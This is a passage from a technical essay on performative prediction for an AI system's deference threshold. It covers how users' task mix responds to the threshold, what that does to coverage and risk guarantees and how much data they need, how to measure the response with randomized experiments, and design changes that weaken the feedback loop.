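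A guarantee about average error can be equally uninformative. Perdomo and Recht point out that a method can reach its coverage target without using any data, by alternating between sets that contain every answer and sets that contain none. An operator could do something similar with the strongly reacting users by deferring every task in seven of every nine rounds and none in the other two. The average risk would be exactly 0.10, but the system would get 45% of tasks wrong in the two rounds without deference. Humans would also do 78% of the work, compared with 53% at the stable threshold.

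To rule out such schedules, the operator could require the average error to be close to the limit separately for rounds with low and high thresholds. Perdomo and Recht give a method that meets this kind of requirement for forecasts of quantiles, such as conformal cutoffs. The method sometimes has to choose at random between two nearly identical forecasts. The proof allows the data to depend on the two options and their probabilities, but not on which one the method picks. That restriction could be a problem for a deference threshold if users changed their behaviour abruptly at a point between the two options.

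## How strong is the feedback, and how much data does it demand?

Continuous updates protect the average error however users respond. But an operator who wants a system to stay reliable once it has settled needs to know how strongly users respond. Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate how the amount of data required grows with the strength of the feedback, and prove that above a certain strength, no amount of data can give a guarantee for every possible environment. Their results concern trained predictors with prediction sets, and only some of them apply to deference thresholds.

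### Coverage at the stable point

In this setting, the operator retrains a predictor until it stops changing. The goal is to produce prediction sets that contain the true answer at least 90% of the time on the data that results from using that stable predictor.

They measure changes in the data by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Two mixes of tasks that differ only in their share of hard tasks, 20% in one and 50% in the other, are 0.3 apart. The sensitivity, L, is an upper bound on how far the data move by this measure per unit change in the deployed predictor.

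Retraining rarely reaches the stable predictor exactly, but the transfer theorem bounds the resulting loss of coverage. Suppose the operator stops at a predictor a distance d from the stable one, then calibrates on fresh data collected while that predictor is in use. Coverage on those data is at least 90%, by the usual argument. The stable predictor's data are at most Ld away in total variation, so the probability that the set contains the true answer differs by at most Ld. Coverage at the stable point is therefore at least 90% minus Ld, which is 88% when L = 0.5 and d = 0.04.

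### Two environments that look alike

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L can be 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage and useful sets at the stable point in every environment. The proof uses a forecaster who announces a probability θ that an outcome will be 1 rather than 0. In one environment, the true probability is θ + e, capped at 1 − e, where e is small. In the other, it is θ − e, with a floor of e. Both environments have L = 1.

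The stable forecasts are at the ceiling and the floor. The outcome eventually is almost always 1 in the first environment and almost always 0 in the second. A set that contains only one answer and covers 90% of outcomes must therefore be {1} in the first environment and {0} in the second.

But the forecaster can't tell which environment is real. With 1,000 observations and e = 0.0005, a forecast of 50% leads to an average of 500.5 ones in the first environment and 499.5 in the second, while the count varies by about 16 by chance. Other forecasts don't help enough either, so any method must either risk giving the wrong answer or include both answers.

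More data doesn't remove the problem, because a smaller e restores it. In any single environment, however, enough data would settle the question. If e were 0.01, then 10,000 observations at a forecast of 50% would give about 5,100 ones or about 4,900, a difference of four standard deviations. The proof also covers a bound such as L ≤ 1.5, but only because that bound allows environments with L = 1. It doesn't show that the problem occurs in every environment with L = 1.5.

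In a simulation of this pair, Mahrous and Di Pietro shrank e as the sample grew. Their method failed in every run with 5,000 or more observations, nearly always because its answer set included both answers. A system that acts only on single-answer sets would then defer everything.

### The cost below L = 1

When L is below 1, useful guarantees are possible, but feedback magnifies estimation errors. If an outcome's true probability is a + Lθ, where θ is the forecast, retraining settles at a/(1 − L), where the forecast equals the true probability. With L = 0.9, the stable forecast is 90% if a is 0.090 and 95% if a is 0.095, so misestimating a by half a percentage point shifts the stable forecast by five points.

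In general, the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Halving a sampling error takes four times as much data, so cancelling this growth takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much, which is 4 times at L = 0.5, about 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that in the worst case no method with informative sets can avoid this growth. If the loss has enough curvature, one method matches this worst-case bound up to logarithmic factors by retraining repeatedly, discarding the early predictors, averaging the later ones and calibrating the average on fresh data.

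They also give a method for finite collections of predictors that drops the curvature condition and needs up to 1/(1 − L)³ times as much data. This guarantee looks too strong, because in the earlier example of a loss without curvature, retraining alternated forever no matter how weak the response was.

In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, they recorded the sample size at which coverage came within two percentage points of its target. The results roughly fit the formula

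n = 107/(1 − L)² + 97.

This gives a requirement of about 200 observations at L = 0, 525 at 0.5 and 1,290 at 0.7. The increase is 2.6-fold at L = 0.5 and 6.3-fold at 0.7, less than the theoretical multipliers, because part of the requirement is fixed. The individual figures are rough because they come from tests of only nine sample sizes.

Another experiment in the paper used a public dataset of borrowers, with simulated applicants who changed their features in response to the model. As these changes grew, the coverage of prediction intervals calibrated on the original data fell well below 90%. Intervals from the retraining method stayed close to 90% coverage but became wider. The comparison confirms that old data can mislead, but the method that lost coverage never used any data from after deployment. An operator who recalibrates regularly would probably get better coverage than that method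 did.

### What L leaves out

L depends on the units in which the operator compares predictors. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a bank that scores applicants from 0 to 1 and lends to those above a cutoff. Getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying, so moving the cutoff changes that chance only for applicants who score between the old and new cutoffs. L is then the effect of a loan multiplied by the highest density of scores. If a loan changes the chance of repaying by 20 percentage points, and at most 3% of applicants fall in any interval 0.01 wide, the highest density is 3 and L is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. If the bank put the same scores on a scale from 0 to 100, L would be 0.006, even though applicants would behave the same way.

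Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) compare models by their predictions instead of their parameters in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*. People react to what a model predicts, and two neural networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. This lets them prove that retraining settles, at least approximately, for neural networks, whose losses lack the curvature that the original theorem requires. In their simulations, people whom a model rejects change some features and try again, much as users might reword a deferred task.

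But their proof needs a stricter measure of how far the data move, the chi-squared divergence, which gives more weight to changes in rare kinds of data. A rise in hard tasks from 1% to 6% has the same total variation as a rise from 50% to 55%, but about 25 times the chi-squared divergence. If hard tasks are absent at one threshold and present at another, the divergence can be infinite, and the guarantee no longer applies.

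In the running example, the total variation distance between the tasks at two thresholds is the difference in h, the share of hard tasks. If λ runs from 0 to 1, L is therefore the steepest slope of h. For the users who react strongly, with h = 1.2 − 1.5λ, L is 1.5. Yet their loop has only one stable threshold, at λ = 0.529, and damped recalibration reaches it in a few rounds.

An L below 1 doesn't ensure that full recalibration settles, either. For example, if h = 0.65 − 0.9λ, then L is 0.9 and the stable threshold is 0.399, but an operator who starts at λ = 0 alternates between 0 and 0.677.

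The loop gain, g, predicts these results better because it accounts for the direction of the response and how much the required threshold depends on the mix. It is also a better guide to how much data the operator needs, because a small calibration error e moves the estimated stable threshold by e/(1 − g). When g is negative, the users' response partly cancels the error instead of magnifying it.

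| Share of hard tasks | L | Data multiplier 1/(1 − L)² | Loop gain g | Data multiplier 1/(1 − g)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5λ | 0.5 | 4 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 − 0.5λ | 0.5 | 4 | −0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.65 − 0.9λ | 0.9 | 100 | −1.30 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 − 1.5λ | 1.5 | No guarantee | −1.33 | 0.18 |

The last column compares the data needed to locate the stable threshold with the data needed for the same precision if users didn't react. The comparison assumes that damping keeps the threshold close to the stable point.

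### When users react to the calibrated number

In Mahrous and Di Pietro's setting, people react to the predictor but not to the cutoff that calibration produces, so the operator can hold the predictor fixed and then calibrate without changing the data. With a deference threshold, people react to the calibrated number itself, so each correction can change the data again.

Confirming a threshold whose risk is close to the limit can take a lot of data. At λ = 0.54, the strongly reacting users produce a risk of 0.095, just under the limit of 0.10. With 1,000 fresh tasks, the standard error is 0.009, too large to confirm that the risk is within the limit. With 10,000, it is 0.003, which is only just small enough.

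However, the operator of a deference system only needs the current threshold to meet the limit on the tasks the system receives, and doesn't need to know about a stable point the system hasn't reached. This is why performative risk control could keep the strongly reacting users within the limit despite an L of 1.5. The two results don't conflict because, as Mahrous and Di Pietro point out, controlling an average loss in this way doesn't generally give prediction sets with the required coverage.

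### Measuring the response

An operator can measure the slope of h by randomly giving groups of users different thresholds and comparing the tasks each group sends. If 45% of tasks are hard in a group with λ = 0.3 and 35% in a group with λ = 0.5, the slope is −0.10/0.20 = −0.5.

With 1,000 tasks per group, the standard error of this slope is about 0.11 if the tasks are independent. But tasks from the same person tend to be alike. If each group consists of 100 people who send ten tasks each, and the correlation between one person's tasks is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.21 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to −0.09. Adding people would narrow this interval more than adding tasks per person. Setting the thresholds further apart would also narrow it, but would expose one of the groups to more errors.

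The operator can find the stable threshold without sorting tasks by difficulty. Recalibrating on each group's tasks separately would give new thresholds of 0.565 for the first group and 0.474 for the second, apart from sampling error. On a straight line through these two results, the deployed and recalibrated thresholds are equal at λ = 0.482, and the true stable threshold is 0.483.

A straight line works here because the response is gradual. In the earlier company example, staff stop sending most hard tasks once the assistant defers half the time. Groups with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 would give a slope of −1.25, and groups at 0.45 and 0.55 would give −5. A slope that gets steeper as the thresholds move closer together is a sign of a sudden change. But a simple model can be the better choice when data are scarce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work showing that a slightly wrong model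 of the response can lead to better decisions than a method that assumes almost nothing about it.

Old logs are a poor substitute for the experiment. If the operator raised λ during a busy season, analysts can't use the logs to separate the effect of the threshold from that of the season. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that when predictions affect outcomes, the operator has to record the predictions, and that some randomness in them can make their effect identifiable. For a deference threshold, this would mean recording the λ in force for every task and assigning it at random.

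Once the operator has estimated the response, they can simulate many rounds of recalibration before trying any on users. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that ordinary retraining works well in such a simulation, though errors in the estimated response carry over into the result.

### Spillover, slow users and outside changes

The experiment gives a misleading estimate if one group's threshold affects what another group sends. For example, two groups of colleagues might each have 1,000 tasks, 400 of them hard. If the group with λ = 0.5 passes 50 hard tasks to the group with λ = 0.3, the shares of hard tasks become 36.8% and 42.9%, which gives a slope of −0.3. If everyone had the same threshold, these transfers would have no purpose, and the slope might be zero. Spillover can also hide a response, for instance if users share advice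 across groups and start to behave alike. Assigning thresholds to whole teams or companies reduces both problems but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that spillover is less of a concern over a short period, at least in online search, where people rarely see what others click. But a short pilot can miss slow responses. If the strongly reacting users move 20% of the remaining distance to their final response each week, the slope after two weeks is −0.54, compared with −1.5 eventually. The operator would estimate a loop gain of about −0.5 and conclude that full recalibration is safe, when the eventual gain is −1.33. After ten weeks, the measured slope would be −1.34. The operator should follow the groups until the difference between them stops growing.

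Swapping the groups' thresholds afterwards would test whether h depends on past thresholds as well as the current one. It does if a group that returns to λ = 0.3 doesn't return to its earlier mix of tasks.

If the operator has to change λ for everyone at once, a stream of tasks that doesn't depend on the threshold can serve as a comparison. A company could draw a random 1% of incoming requests before staff decide who will handle them. Suppose when λ rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the share of hard tasks falls from 45% to 30% among those sent to the system, and from 50% to 45% in the random sample. If outside changes affected both shares equally, about 10 of the 15 points seem to come from the threshold. The sample would also keep supplying labelled hard tasks after users stop sending them to the system. But the operator shouldn't simply add the sample to the calibration data, because its mix of tasks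 differs from what the system receives.

### Learning about thresholds nobody has tried

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, show how a single deployment can provide information about settings the operator hasn't tried. As in performative risk control, they start from the loss another setting would have had on the current data and add an allowance for how the data might change in response to that setting. They also subtract the allowance, which lets them rule out settings that are sure to do badly.

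For example, an operator might run λ = 0.5, find that 35% of tasks are hard, and know that the slope of h is at most 0.5 in either direction. On the current tasks, λ = 0.3 would have a risk of 0.133. Switching could change the share of hard tasks by up to 0.1, and so the risk by up to 0.028. The true risk is therefore between 0.105 and 0.161, and the operator can rule out λ = 0.3 without trying it. By the same reasoning, the risk at λ = 0.6 is between 0.068 and 0.084, which is within the limit.

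If the operator recorded only the risk of 0.095 at λ = 0.5, and not the individual tasks, neither conclusion would follow.

Jagadeesan and colleagues turn these bounds into an algorithm that tries settings spread across the plausible range, discards those that can't be the best, and searches the rest more finely. They prove that the total excess loss during the search depends mainly on how complicated the users' response is, even if the risk changes irregularly between settings. But the algorithm may deploy a poor setting to learn about nearby ones. It also looks for the lowest loss, which a deference system reaches by always deferring. An operator would do better to use the bounds without the algorithm and try only thresholds the bounds show to be safe.

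### Performative power

The slope of h describes the response to a small change in the threshold. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a measure of how much a company could change people's behaviour in total. Each action the company could take would move users' data some average distance from its current state, and performative power is the largest of these averages.

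For a deference system, the actions could be all thresholds from 0 to 1, and the data could be the share of hard tasks that each user sends. If some threshold would make half the users raise this share by 20 percentage points and the other half lower it by 20, the company's power would be at least 0.2, even if the overall mix stayed the same. The loop would not affect the average risk, but individual users would notice a large change.

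Any one experiment gives only a lower bound on performative power, because another action might have a larger effect. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, a rise of about 21% over the second position's average. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later experiment with a browser extension, in which consistently moving the top search result down reduced its traffic by as much as 66%. Researchers can therefore measure such responses in real users, but people may react less to a deference threshold than to the order of search results.

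Hardt and colleagues prove that a company with little performative power can gain little by anticipating the response. In the running example, if no threshold could change the share of hard tasks by more than 5 percentage points, ignoring the response would raise the risk by at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. An operator with a risk limit of 0.10 could simply calibrate to 0.08.

In their model, good alternatives reduce a company's power, because people won't go to much trouble to satisfy its rule if they can easily leave. This may not hold for routing, because people drive the loop by taking hard tasks elsewhere, which is easier when another system or a specialist is available. Employees with only one assistant and nobody else to ask may hardly react to its threshold.

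### Ways to weaken the loop

If L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro advise operators to reduce the predictor's effect on decisions rather than collect more data. Since tasks that don't depend on the threshold make the loop more stable, the operator of a deference system could assign some tasks by a fixed rule instead of letting users choose. Some users would then have to give the system tasks they would rather send elsewhere.

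Making deferrals easier on users might also help. If the system passes a deferred task straight to a reviewer, who answers in the same place, users have less reason to withhold similar tasks. Nobody seems to have tested whether this changes what users send, and users may still notice that some answers take longer.

Updating a model less often gives users fewer changes to respond to, but doesn't make them less responsive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing a model after every data point with collecting many points between releases. Frequent releases work well when users respond weakly, but larger, less frequent updates settle faster when users respond strongly. The larger updates also require fewer releases in total, but more data.

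A better model weakens the loop even if users behave as before, because the required threshold depends less on the mix of tasks. If the error rate on hard tasks falls from 45% to 25%, the loop gain for the users who react strongly changes from −1.33 to −1.06. The improvement is modest because the stable threshold also falls, to 0.406, so the system acts on more tasks.

Separate thresholds for easy and hard tasks can remove this loop. The system could act on every easy task, with an error rate of 5%, and defer 77.8% of hard ones, which brings their risk down to 10%. The overall risk is then between 5% and 10% whatever mix users send, and recalibrating on a different mix gives the same two thresholds. This can also save human work. When 20% of tasks are hard, reviewers get 156 of every 1,000, compared with 231 under the single threshold.

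To do this, the system must recognise hard tasks before acting on them. If it mistakes 10% of hard tasks for easy ones and acts on all of those, the risk rises from 0.093 when half the tasks are hard to 0.118 when 80% are.
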